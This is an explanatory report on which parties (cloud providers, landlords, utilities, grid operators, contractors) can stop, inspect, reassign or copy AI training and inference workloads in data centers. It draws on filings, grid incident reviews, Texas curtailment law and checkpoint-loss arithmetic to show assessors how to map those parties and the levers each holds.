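# Who can stop, inspect, reassign or copy AI workloads in a data center

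## The layers of an AI data center and four powers over a workload

An AI data center is a building that houses, powers and cools thousands of specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and links them so they can work together on one problem. Companies use these sites for training and inference. Training produces a model by running through a large body of data and gradually adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests. A workload is either kind of job, along with its code, data and weights. A tenant is a company that runs its workload on machines or in a building that another party operates.

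Many sites have several operators. One firm may run the building, another may rent out the machines inside it, a third may write the software that starts them, and a fourth may carry the network traffic. Each can affect the tenant's workload, in ways that may depend little on what it owns or what its contract allows.

### From the model down to the power line

For a training run, engineers at the AI developer write the model software, which splits the model and its data across many GPUs and assigns each GPU its computations. They submit the job to a scheduler, a program that assigns machines to jobs and sets when each job runs. A cloud provider supplies the machines through its control plane, the software it uses to create, place, pause, move and delete customers' machines. On many clouds, each server also runs a hypervisor, which divides the server into virtual machines and can normally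 read their memory. A tenant can instead rent bare metal, a physical server on which the provider runs no hypervisor. The provider still controls the network, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on cloud companies as go-betweens for AI regulators.

Firmware, further down, is the low-level software that starts each device and governs what it will do. Some of it runs the management controller, a small separate computer in the server that can switch the server on or off remotely. The chips do the arithmetic. The building provides cooling, guards and locked doors, and electricity reaches the racks from the grid or an on-site plant through transformers and breakers. The network has two parts. Fast links inside the cluster let GPUs exchange results at every step. At the largest scale, these links join several buildings, as in the Meta cluster of about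 100,000 GPUs that Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. Telecom carriers connect the site to the outside world.

A user's query travels over a carrier's lines to the site, where routing software picks a server that already has the weights in memory, and the answer goes back the same way. Serving the query depends on the same control plane, firmware, chips, building and power supply as a large training run. But it also needs the outside network throughout, while the training run exchanges little with the internet once it is under way.

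Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) shows how many companies one training run can involve. In late 2025, the developer Upstage trained a 102-billion-parameter language model on a cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers. Five organizations, including the Korean software firm Lablup, jointly operated the cluster. At first the run took more than eight hours to start when it should have taken minutes. No single team could find the cause in its own records, so the five had to put their measurements on one timeline to trace the delay to the way the training software read from storage.

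| Layer | Who usually runs it | In the 504-GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Model software | AI developer | Upstage |
| Job scheduler | AI developer, cloud provider or a software vendor | Lablup |
| Control plane and hypervisor | Cloud provider | SK Telecom |
| Storage, alongside the servers | Cloud provider or a storage vendor | VAST Data |
| Firmware | Chip and server makers write it; the provider installs it | NVIDIA, as hardware partner |
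| Chips | Cloud provider, or a developer with its own machines | NVIDIA, as hardware partner |
| Building | Facility operator: the cloud provider or a landlord | – |
| Power supply | Utility or on-site plant, then the facility operator | – |
| Network | Provider inside the site, carriers outside | – |

The last three rows are blank because Lablup's list of joint operators assigns nobody to the building, the power supply or the network. SK Telecom is a carrier, but the list gives its role as cloud operations. Whoever operated the building or supplied its power could have halted the run.

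### The four powers

Operational control is the practical ability to change what happens to a workload, regardless of who owns the machines or has the legal right to do so. It consists of four powers: stopping a workload, inspecting it, reassigning its hardware to other work, and copying its weights and data to run the model elsewhere. A lever is a specific means of using one of these powers, such as a circuit breaker, an administrator account or the key that signs firmware updates.

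A party can hold one of these powers without the others. A utility can stop a workload while learning only how much electricity it uses. A storage administrator may be able to copy a model without being able to stop it. A party that can only stop a workload can prevent others from running it, but taking over the compute or the model also requires one of the other powers.

Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider could inspect by how close it is to the customer's secrets. Providers already have names, payment details, hours of use, power draw and traffic between servers, and some also log how hard each chip works. They do not normally collect code, data or training settings. The less sensitive information can still reveal what kind of workload is running. In one line of research that the paper cites, software using only technical readings from the servers distinguished AI workloads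 of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that the researchers mostly ran those workloads themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial cloud.

Data centers routinely reassign hardware from one job to another. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training system, WeChat-YATT, that tries to save a job's progress one extra time when online services need the job's hardware back. In the Lablup cluster, operators kept suspect servers out of the big run by placing small jobs on them. The scheduler there started a job only when it could assign every server the job needed. The big run needed 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, so anyone able to tie up four could keep it from restarting.

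### Owning, being allowed to, and being able to

Suppose an investment fund buys a cluster, places it in a rented hall and leases it to a cloud company for five years. The fund owns every chip but has no administrator account and no badge to enter the hall. It can sue, sell the cluster or decline to renew the lease, but it cannot immediately pause a job.

Countries can end up in a similar position. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected public records on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. These figures are rough because the researchers couldn't identify an operator for more than half of the projects. A government that pays for a local data center may still have a foreign firm running it. The firm's home government gains a legal claim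 rather than control, and the claim's effect depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation.

The opposite case is a technician at a cloud provider who administers the hosts beneath a customer's virtual machines. She could read the virtual machines' memory, but her employer's terms forbid it unless the cluster's health requires it or the law compels it, and an audit log records who accessed what. Heim and colleagues describe such rules as the norm. They also write that providers typically cannot inspect customers' code and data, by design, which is in some tension with keeping audit logs, since these are useful only where access is possible. Hardware protections can limit what the technician is able to access, while the rules only deter her from using the access she has.

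*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes the same distinction for states and regions. In that paper, legal sovereignty means jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, while operational sovereignty means the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it and act on it.

### Why a training run and a service are exposed differently

A training run that is stopped can resume from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer state (running averages that shape the next adjustment), the step counter, the state of the random-number generators and a few smaller items.

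The time lost to a stop depends mainly on how long ago the job last saved a checkpoint. If stops come at random, the average loss of work is half the interval between checkpoints. Lablup's cluster saved every 2.2 hours for most of the run, so the expected loss was about 67 minutes. The measured average over 23 abnormal endings was 59 minutes. Reloading took a median of another 31 minutes, so an unannounced stop set the job back roughly an hour and a half, plus any wait for working machines. When operators ended the job themselves just after a save, they lost three to six minutes.

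The tenant can shrink this exposure by saving more often. A standard formula puts the best interval between saves at √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. With saves of 18 seconds and a failure every 56 hours, the best interval is about 45 minutes, a third of the interval the cluster used.

A stopped run can resume only if the tenant can reach both a checkpoint and enough machines. A tenant that keeps its only checkpoints in the provider's storage may lose both if the provider closes its account. Each checkpoint is also a copy of the model that can be moved elsewhere. In the Lablup cluster, each one was about 1.3 terabytes and they accumulated on shared storage, so whoever administers that storage may be able to copy the weights without access to a GPU.

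Training is also fragile because, in the usual synchronous design, every GPU waits for all the others at each step, so one failed chip halts the job. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes and takes up to 10 minutes to recover, which leaves as little as 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful work. Their remedy divides the cluster into replicas of thousands of GPUs each and lets the others keep training while one restarts. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful time to 80%. It also weakens some ways of stopping a run, because switching off one rack, or even one building, may now only slow it.

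Interrupting inference destroys less work than interrupting training, but it disrupts service immediately. A server that only answers requests has no progress to lose, and the *Guide* estimates that a failed one can reload the weights and return in under a minute. Service lost during an outage, however, can't be recovered. In June 2025 a routine operating-system update cut many of OpenAI's cloud-hosted GPU servers off the network. Errors stayed near 5% for about two hours while engineers shifted load, then peaked at about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests from other companies' software. Spare capacity delayed the larger failure by those two hours, and capacity elsewhere would have delayed it longer. Cruzes rates inference as easier to move than training, which depends on tightly coupled machines in one place.

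When a data center hosts other companies, an outage there can affect them too. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that an outage at SpaceXAI's compute center in Memphis on September 3, 2026 took down its chatbot Grok, with some services out for about three and a half hours, and that the company apologized to its "impacted compute partners." Claude and ChatGPT failed the same morning, but no public information confirms a common cause.

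Some workloads combine training and serving. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, so part of the cluster serves the model while another part trains it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs, with over 100 million attempts. The *Survey* covers a system in which the serving part keeps generating while the trainer recovers. Stopping only some of the servers that make attempts slows such a run, while stopping the trainer halts the learning.

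### Five questions to ask of any lever

Two parties that can both stop a workload may still differ greatly in how much control they have. Five questions show how they differ.

1. How fast does it work? A breaker acts at once. Tying up servers in the scheduler does nothing until the job next restarts.
2. How selective is it? A provider can close one customer's account. A power cut to a hall takes every tenant in it.
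3. Would the tenant notice? A dead service is obvious, though its cause may not be. Slowness is harder to read. One slow server delays a whole synchronous run, and Lablup's operators spotted such servers only by comparing speeds between sessions, so deliberate throttling could pass for bad hardware. Copying may leave no trace in the workload at all.
4. Can it be reversed? OpenAI needed more than 15 hours to undo the June update fully, partly because it had no emergency tool for restoring the servers' network connections. Nobody can recall copied weights.
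5. Who else must cooperate? That update ran on an automatic daily schedule, so nobody had to agree to anything that night. Other levers need a second company's staff, a signature or a key.

Accidents help answer these questions because they trigger controls that nobody would agree to test. After a hardware replacement in the Lablup cluster, GPU licenses were not renewed, and the affected servers could not rejoin the pool. Restarts failed for hours even though the machines were still in their racks. Licensing was therefore a means of control that acted slowly and directly affected only a few servers, but still held up a 60-server job.

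### Compute providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues gave an early systematic account of such abilities, but their purpose was to examine what cloud companies could do for governments that want to regulate advanced AI. They named four roles for these companies. As securers, they protect sites, networks and customers' models. As record keepers, they log how much computing each customer uses. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and the type and size of their workloads. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off access.

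The paper assesses what providers could feasibly do in 2024. It rates record keeping and cutting off an account as highly feasible, and providers already did both. They could not block a particular model, or check what data went into it, without looking at the customer's code or data. Security measures were probably good enough against opportunists but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. The provider's strongest power was therefore to cut off a customer's whole account, though it could not easily tell which of the customer's models justified doing so.

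A provider that can enforce a regulator's rule can also use the same powers for its own purposes. Heim and colleagues want oversight of providers too, but they stress the danger of collusion, where the developer and provider are the same firm or close partners and both gain from false reports. They give less attention to conflicts between a provider and its tenant.

Later work has mostly extended the scheme. *Beyond Training* (2026) applies it to inference on the grounds that the companies that allocate training clusters also serve requests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out a procedure for record keeping. For each customer, the provider multiplies a chip's peak speed by its utilization, the seconds in use and the number of chips, and reports the total twice a year to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. Because the provider does the measuring,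 the figure's accuracy depends on the provider's logs and honesty.

Critics doubt how far these powers reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that nobody has systematically tested workload classifiers against customers who disguise their jobs, and that a customer whom one provider turns away can split its work among others. On splitting, Heim and colleagues argued that a next-generation model usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so a customer would need more than ten large providers to stay under a threshold set just above current models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) questions whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. *Beyond Training* also reports the objection that capable models with openly published weights do not depend on a handful of clouds, because anyone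 can download them. This is a serious problem for a regulator trying to reach every copy of a model, but open weights do little to free a tenant from the provider's control when its training run is already on the provider's machines.

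## Finding out who operates each layer

An assessor has to identify the parties before asking what each can do to a workload. The first step is to make a table with one row per layer and columns for who owns the layer, who runs it day to day, who holds the administrator credentials (the passwords, keys or badges that let someone change its settings), and which supplier can reach it remotely. One company may fill every column of a row, but a landlord can also own a cooling plant that a contractor runs and the manufacturer adjusts remotely.

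A cloud company running its own site is the simplest arrangement. The entries below are what an assessor might expect before seeing evidence about a particular site. "Provider" means the cloud company, and "unknown" marks a cell that can't be filled in from a general rule.

| Layer | Owner | Daily operator | Administrator credentials | Supplier with remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model software and scheduler | Customer | Customer | Customer, plus the provider if it manages the scheduler | Unknown |
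| Control plane and storage | Provider | Provider | Provider | Unknown |
| Chips and firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider | Chip or server maker, if a support contract allows it |
| Building | Provider | Provider or a contractor | Provider or the contractor | Makers of cooling and door systems, if a support contract allows it |
| Power supply | Utility outside, provider inside | Utility outside, provider or a contractor inside | Same as daily operator | Unknown |
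| Network | Carriers outside, provider inside | Carriers outside, provider inside | Same as daily operator | Unknown |

Three other arrangements are common. Each changes some rows and leaves the rest as they were.

| Arrangement | Layer | Owner | Daily operator | Administrator credentials | Supplier with remote access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist GPU cloud in a leased building | Building | Landlord | Landlord, GPU cloud or a contractor | Depends on the lease | Unknown |
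| | Power inside the site | Landlord, sometimes the GPU cloud | Landlord, GPU cloud or a contractor | Depends on the lease | Unknown |
| Lab renting a whole cluster from another firm | Chips and firmware | Provider or a finance company | Provider | Provider, plus the lab for the software it installs | Chip or server maker, if a support contract allows it |
| | Building | Provider or a landlord | Provider, landlord or a contractor | Unknown | Unknown |
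| Isolated government installation | All software, chips and firmware | Agency or a vendor | Agency or a contractor | Agency or a contractor | None, by design |
| | Building and inside network | Agency | Agency or a contractor | Agency or a contractor | None, by design |

The rented cluster changes relatively few cells, because the provider still runs the control plane and the machines. An isolated installation has no link to the internet, so no supplier should be able to log in from outside. But suppliers still write the updates that someone carries in, and their technicians may visit, so the assessor should record those people in the last column instead. Agencies can also classify contracts and site plans, so most cells for such a site may have to stay unknown.

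### How much CoreWeave leases

Specialist GPU clouds can depend heavily on landlords. CoreWeave (2026), the largest of them, told investors in its securities filing for the first quarter of 2026 that its existing data centers were in leased buildings. Its *1Q26 Results* (2026), a one-page summary for the same quarter, lists 49 active data centers. Together, the two documents imply that it leased all 49.

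That figure is an inference, since neither document has a site-by-site list. *Neoclouds* (2026), a survey of six GPU clouds by the newsletter Measured AI, is slightly more cautious, saying that CoreWeave leases "essentially all" of the 49. The newsletter also reports that CoreWeave has bought a facility in Kenilworth, New Jersey, for $322 million, though CoreWeave describes Kenilworth as a joint venture and a first step toward developing its own sites. By the second quarter the count had risen to 51, according to CoreWeave's *2Q26 Results* (2026), and *Neoclouds* forecast that the first self-built site would open later in 2026. The leased share may therefore have fallen below 100% since.

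When a company leases its data centers, several cells remain unresolved. CoreWeave warned that it "may or may not" control the generators and fuel tanks, depending on the lease and the number of tenants, and that it could need both the landlord and the utility to restore power after an outage. It also said outright that it does not control the operation of these buildings. Yet CoreWeave tells customers in the business section of its *2025 Annual Report*, "We handle the complexity of hardware, facilities, and operations." The outright statement to investors deserves more weight than either this sales language or the lists of possible problems, which lawyers draft broadly to protect the company from lawsuits.

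CoreWeave used the same sentence about generators in its annual report, when it had 43 sites, so the sentence describes a general position and is not enough to fill in a cell for any one building. Such passages can also be out of date. The annual report lists Canada among the places where CoreWeave operates, but its risk warning about leased sites mentions only the United States, Europe and the United Kingdom.

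An assessor can fill in the building row only from the terms for a particular site. *Neoclouds* describes three different arrangements that Nscale, another GPU cloud, has in three American states. In West Virginia, Nscale owns the campus it is developing. In North Carolina, it has a license to use space owned by WhiteFiber. In Ward County, Texas, it rents a former bitcoin mine from Ionic Digital under a triple-net lease, in which the tenant pays for taxes, insurance and maintenance, so Nscale or a contractor it hires probably maintains the building, even though Ionic owns it. If Nscale becomes insolvent, its customer Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days. An assessor should list this right with the operator's name and the date of the evidence.

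### Which evidence settles a cell

Evidence deserves more trust the more specific it is to the site and the more its author would lose by getting it wrong. The public sources rank roughly as follows on these two criteria.

| Evidence | Cells it can settle | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Lease or hosting contract | Owner and daily operator of the building and its power | Very far for the site and dates it covers, but companies seldom publish the full text |
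| Support contract | Supplier with remote access | Very far, though few become public unless a government is the buyer |
| Securities filing | Owner, landlord, large tenants | Far on ownership, because false statements carry legal liability; little help on single sites or credentials |
| Grid connection agreement | Who holds the site's connection to the grid | Far on who signed, but the signer may be a developer that has since sold |
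| Permit | Who answers for construction or backup generators | Far on the applicant at the time; a later sale can make it stale |
| Security certification | Which company runs an audited service, and where | Moderately, after checking which sites and services the audit covered |
| Job advertisement | Who employs the on-site technicians, and which systems they administer | As a lead, since it shows only a plan to hire |
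| Press release, map label or satellite image | Whether a site exists, and who its customers are | As a lead on who operates it |

No single source covers the whole table. The last two columns are the hardest to fill from public records, because companies have little reason to publish who holds their passwords. An assessor with legal powers or a contractual right of audit should ask for the support contracts and a current list of administrator accounts to fill those columns. A journalist will usually have to rely on job advertisements and former staff.

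Securities filings can reveal information about a company that publishes nothing itself, because its suppliers and landlords have to report to their own investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counted 999 US filings that named the AI developer Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026, none of them Anthropic's own. Most came from investment funds listing their holdings, but one, from the data center company TeraWulf, disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, due for delivery in late 2027 and early 2028. The lease establishes who the landlord and tenant are, but not who will run the building.

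The landlord in that lease is Raylan Data LLC, a TeraWulf subsidiary, and the tenant in Ward County is Nscale Ward County LLC. Permits and grid agreements may list only names like these, so an assessor who searches for the parent company could miss the documents.

Larger deals can be harder to find than smaller ones. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic's two largest computing supply arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in the suppliers' filings only within company-wide totals. Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a vehicle that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. It called the beneficiary "a customer" in its filing but named Anthropic in its press release. A CoreWeave agreement with Anthropic, reported at $6.8 billion, appeared in a press release but in none of the 2026 filings that Cape Fear Advisors searched. Press releases are therefore worth searching despite their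 low rank, mainly to identify customers.

A filing may also summarize a contract without attaching it. When SpaceX disclosed a deal to rent computing capacity to Anthropic, staff at the US securities regulator asked whether the company had considered filing the agreement itself. Publishing an agreement moves the evidence from the third row of the ranking to the first, even if the company blacks out the prices.

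Records can also be poor when a company is legally liable for them. CoreWeave's managers concluded that the company's disclosure controls were not effective as of March 31, 2026. The faults they described were in accounting systems and staffing and had caused no material misstatement, so they cast more doubt on the financial detail than on the statement that CoreWeave leases its buildings. Leases that have not yet begun do not appear on CoreWeave's balance sheet, so an assessor looking for its next landlords has to read the notes to the accounts.

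Security audit reports can also settle who operates a data center's doors and cameras. CoreWeave requires its data center landlords to stay compliant with SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. A SOC 2 report should describe the services the landlord runs and the controls it leaves to its customers or to other firms. A compliance badge on a website doesn't show what the auditor examined.

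### Where assessors go wrong

The name on a building or a map may belong to the owner, the builder, the tenant or the customer. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX*, a page in the research group's atlas of data centers, uses satellite images and an earnings call to show that seven buildings are running. The page is named after the tenant, CoreWeave, which leases the site from Core Scientific. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific for $9 billion, but Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down in October 2025. Satellite images are good evidence that a hall exists and that its cooling is running, but they cannot show who operates it.

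Different companies own, lease and use the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. *Neoclouds* reports that Crusoe developed the campus but sold 92.3% of the joint venture that owns it to the real-estate arm of Blue Owl, an investment company, in October 2024, almost a year before the site went live. Oracle leases the site for 15 years, installs the chips and runs its cloud there, and OpenAI uses the computing. The phrase "OpenAI's data center" therefore identifies only the customer. The name "Abilene" is also ambiguous, because Crusoe is now building a second campus there for Microsoft. Financial documents can mislead too. Google guarantees the leases at all five sites of the GPU cloud Fluidstack, which makes it answerable for the rent but is not evidence that its staff run anything there.

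Subcontracted staff are easy to overlook because the main companies' filings may not name their employer. CoreWeave had 2,189 employees and 43 data centers at the end of 2025, or about 51 people per site even if all of its employees, including software engineers and salespeople, had worked in data centers. Buildings that run around the clock need several shifts of guards, electricians and technicians. Other firms probably supply many of these workers, and CoreWeave says it buys maintenance from third parties. An assessor should ask which company employs the night shift, and whether a contractor can send a replacement without the tenant's approval.

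An exclusive rental keeps other customers off the machines, but the provider may still have access. CoreWeave rents out bare metal, so it has no hypervisor through which to read a customer's memory. But its Mission Control software manages individual servers, racks and the whole fleet, and can start repairs automatically or report faults to CoreWeave's staff. Separate processors in the data center keep tenants isolated from one another and take over some networking and security work. A lab that rents every server in a hall should therefore list the provider in the operator column and ask which credentials the provider keeps. The same applies to a building with a single tenant, such as the two that EdgeConneX is building for the GPU cloud Lambda, until the lease shows who will run the power and control the doors.

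Finally, a project with no identified operator may still have an American or Chinese one. Richardson and colleagues found no American or Chinese operator for 74% of the projects they collected outside the United States, but that figure includes the 53% of projects with no identified operator at all. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 18%, the known figure, to 71%, the figure if every unidentified operator were American. Weighted by investment, the range is 48% to 84%. The true figures are unlikely to be at the top of either range, but the data alone cannot rule it out.

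An entry in that collection can name the operator of only one layer, because the researchers counted a company as an operator if it either ran the site or provided cloud services from it. A local firm might run the building while an American company runs the control plane. These are separate rows in an operator table, and filling in one leaves the other unknown. For each unknown cell, the assessor should list the parties that could plausibly fill it and treat each as possibly in control until evidence rules it out.

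## Checking who controls power, cooling and entry to the building

The parties listed in the power and building rows of an operator table can often stop a workload without an account on any server. How much stops, and for how long, depends on where they interrupt the supply and what backup sits between that point and the servers.

### From the grid to the chip

Electricity usually reaches a large site at high voltage. Transformers in a substation lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of large breakers, divides the supply among buildings and halls. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually powered by batteries, covers short interruptions. Smaller breakers feed the racks, where power supplies convert the current for the servers and their chips.

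| Point in the chain | Who can usually open the circuit | What loses its supply | What can keep the servers running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission line or utility substation | Utility, sometimes on the grid operator's order | One site or several | Batteries for minutes, then generators while fuel lasts |
| On-site power plant | Plant operator; a fuel supplier can also starve it | Whatever the plant feeds | The grid, if connected, or the same backup |
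| Site substation and main switchgear | Facility operator, or the utility if it owns them | A campus, building or hall | The same backup, if it connects below the open breaker |
| UPS output | Facility operator or a maintenance contractor | Part of a hall | A second feed or batteries in the racks |
| Breaker for a row or rack | Facility operator | One rack or a few | A second feed or batteries in the racks |
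| Power supply in a rack or server | Cluster provider, or anyone at the rack | One rack or server | Nothing, unless a spare supply takes over |

NERC, which writes reliability standards for the North American grid, reports in its *Incident Review* (2025) that a central uninterruptible power supply (UPS) typically carries 2 to 5 megawatts and a rack-mounted one 3 to 4 kilowatts. The batteries only have to last until a generator starts. In another design, a spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

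If each GPU draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, a central UPS supports 1,000 to 2,500 GPUs. That is at most 2.5% of a 100,000-GPU cluster, but losing them would halt a synchronous training run until it restarted on other machines.

Many sites feed each rack through two separate paths, so opening one breaker may not cut its power. An assessor should ask for the single-line diagram, which shows every breaker and feed, and the tested running time of the batteries and generators. Some halls have no generators for their GPUs, because a training run can resume from a checkpoint. Sites with their own power plants depend less on the utility but more on fuel suppliers and air permits, which are at issue in the litigation over gas turbines in Memphis.

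Backup power doesn't help if someone cuts the supply between the backup and the servers. Many data halls have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires and electrocutions, that disconnects the batteries as well as the grid, so anyone who can reach it can stop every tenant's workloads in the room.

### When the site disconnects itself

Site equipment can also switch a data center to backup power before any person decides to. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a part failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect the line, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid, all of it from data centers. NERC found that the data centers' own controls had moved them to backup power, and that the utility's equipment had disconnected none of the load. PJM, the grid operator for much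 of the eastern United States, places the event in the area of the Virginia utility Dominion.

Most of the loss came from controls that count voltage dips. A typical setting switches the site to backup power after three dips within a minute and keeps it there until someone manually reconnects it. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. The workloads probably kept running, since NERC describes a switch to backup power and reports no computing failures.

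People had nevertheless made the decision in advance by choosing the settings. According to NERC, equipment vendors choose some of them and data center operators choose others, including the number of dips. An assessor should therefore ask who can change these settings and whether a UPS maker can do so remotely.

A larger event followed in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. After a line failed, 2,970 megawatts of data center load switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of data center load to disconnect. In all, PJM's load fell by about 3,800 megawatts. PJM's operating committee chair said that a routine fault of this kind should not have disconnected any data centers.

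### What a grid operator may order

Texas has given its grid operator unusually explicit powers over data centers. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) applies to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which handles about 90% of the state's demand. The law sets out four ways to reduce a large customer's load.

| Measure | Sites covered | When it applies | Notice |
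|---|---|---|---|
| Utility cuts the customer's load | Sites connected at transmission voltage after 2025, except some critical industrial and gas sites | The grid is short of power and utilities are cutting off ordinary customers | Utility confers with the customer where feasible |
| Customer must use backup or cut its load | New or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, with backup for at least half their demand | An emergency in which ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come |
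| Customer sharing an existing power plant's connection must cut its load | New sites above 75 megawatts, if the state commission imposes the condition | Grid emergencies | 30 minutes to comply under the commission's rules |
| Customer is paid to cut its load | Volunteers of at least 75 megawatts | An expected emergency | At least 24 hours |

The commission can lower the 75-megawatt threshold in the second and third rows. The rule in the first row has no such threshold, and it requires utilities to install any necessary switching equipment before they connect the customer. An assessor can therefore expect a utility to have a tested way to cut off a Texas site that connected at transmission voltage in 2026, but should ask for the test record.

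The third measure had an early test in July 2026, when the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a 260-megawatt AI data center, with room for more than 100,000 GPUs, beside a 265.5-megawatt wind farm. According to White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* (2026), a law firm's summary, an earlier data center at the same connection already had to shut down in emergencies, so the developer, Crusoe, and the new site's operator, Ensign, called a second shutdown double-counting. The commission disagreed because the new site, if it kept running, would use the wind power that the first shutdown was supposed to free for the grid. Both sites must therefore be able to cut their full load, 525.5 megawatts in all, within 30 minutes and without being paid to do so.

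Crusoe also argued that such fast shutdowns would damage servers and could lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the company had accepted in return for a faster connection. Under the order, ERCOT should give 60 minutes' warning "when practicable". The order also allows for physical disconnection by breaker if necessary, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Its conditions also bind later owners. Crusoe had already transferred the project to Ensign in March, so an assessor who searched only for orders against the current owner could miss an older one against the site.

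Even then, an order to leave the grid may not stop the computing. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that this kind of site now essentially needs enough backup to carry its whole load off the grid for a meaningful time, but Talley called that an untested assumption. If it is right, the grid operator can stop the workload only once the backup runs out.

Texas adopted another set of rules in July 2026, requiring data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances like those in Virginia. ERCOT had counted 28 events since the start of 2023 in which at least 100 megawatts of such load tripped off. According to Kenteel, an engineering firm cited by Utility Dive, a site that fails to comply gets 90 days to investigate, another 90 to write a plan and 180 to carry it out. But if ERCOT sees an imminent risk to the grid, it can order the site off at once and keep it off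 until the site proves it complies. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* also reports that such orders are possible.

This power could be much stronger than emergency curtailment because it has no fixed end, but it is legally contested. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, argued that the commission had no authority to impose such duties directly on retail customers. The commission's staff replied that delegated authority was enough.

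Texas can also deny power to sites that have not yet opened. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections during an audit of projects in the queue (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The state is asking for each project's ownership and controlling interests, which could help fill in an operator table if the state publishes the answers. On September 18 the Public Utility Commission adopted connection standards after dropping a proposed non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT's new connection process also has a path for large customers that agree to let it curtail their power use. A developer can therefore give ERCOT the right to curtail a site's power, in exchange for a connection, before any tenant has signed a contract.

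Federal rules are at an earlier stage. On July 16, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit its first enforceable standards for data centers and similar loads by December 31. PJM doesn't expect rules requiring these sites to stay connected through grid disturbances until 2027, and in its account it mentions no new federal power to order a site off the grid.

### What a sudden cut costs

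Suppose a training run on 100,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and the power fails at a random moment. The last checkpoint is on average 15 minutes old, so the run loses 100,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 GPU-hours of work. Each hour without power wastes another 100,000 GPU-hours of capacity. More generally, with N GPUs, T hours between saves, and D hours until training resumes, the average loss is N × (T/2 + D) GPU-hours.

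Once the outage lasts more than 15 minutes, the idle time therefore exceeds the work lost in the cut. After four hours, the idle time reaches 400,000 GPU-hours, 16 times the lost work.

A real run of this size would probably save more often than every 30 minutes. At the failure rate Salpekar and colleagues estimated, only about one 30-minute interval in five would pass without a failure. Saving every five minutes would reduce the average loss of work to about 4,200 GPU-hours, but it would not reduce the loss from the outage itself. Splitting the run into replicas, as they propose, would not help if a site-wide cut stopped every replica at once.

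Advance notice also limits lost work. With the 30 minutes that Texas allows, a tenant that gets the warning can save just before the shutdown and lose almost nothing. The order goes to the site or its utility, so the tenant needs a contract requiring the facility operator to pass it on immediately.

The assessor should also find out who can turn the power back on. In Virginia, the load disconnected in seconds, but people had to reconnect most of it by hand. Restoring a site after a utility cut may require the utility, the landlord and the cluster provider to act together, and any of them can prolong the outage by doing nothing.

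### Losing the coolant

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through a metal cold plate on each chip and carries the heat to a coolant distribution unit. Pumps in that unit keep the coolant moving, and a heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop. Chillers or outdoor coolers then release the heat into the air.

| Point in the chain | Who can usually stop it | What overheats | Time before chips slow or stop |
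|---|---|---|---|
| Valve or hose at a rack | Anyone at the rack | One rack | Probably seconds |
| Pumps in the distribution unit | Cluster provider, facility operator or a maker with remote access | A few racks or a row | Probably seconds, up to about half a minute |
| Building water loop | Facility operator or its contractor | A hall or building | Longer, depending on the volume of coolant |
| Chillers or outdoor coolers | Facility operator or its contractor | A hall or building | Longer still, if the loop or a tank holds enough cold water |

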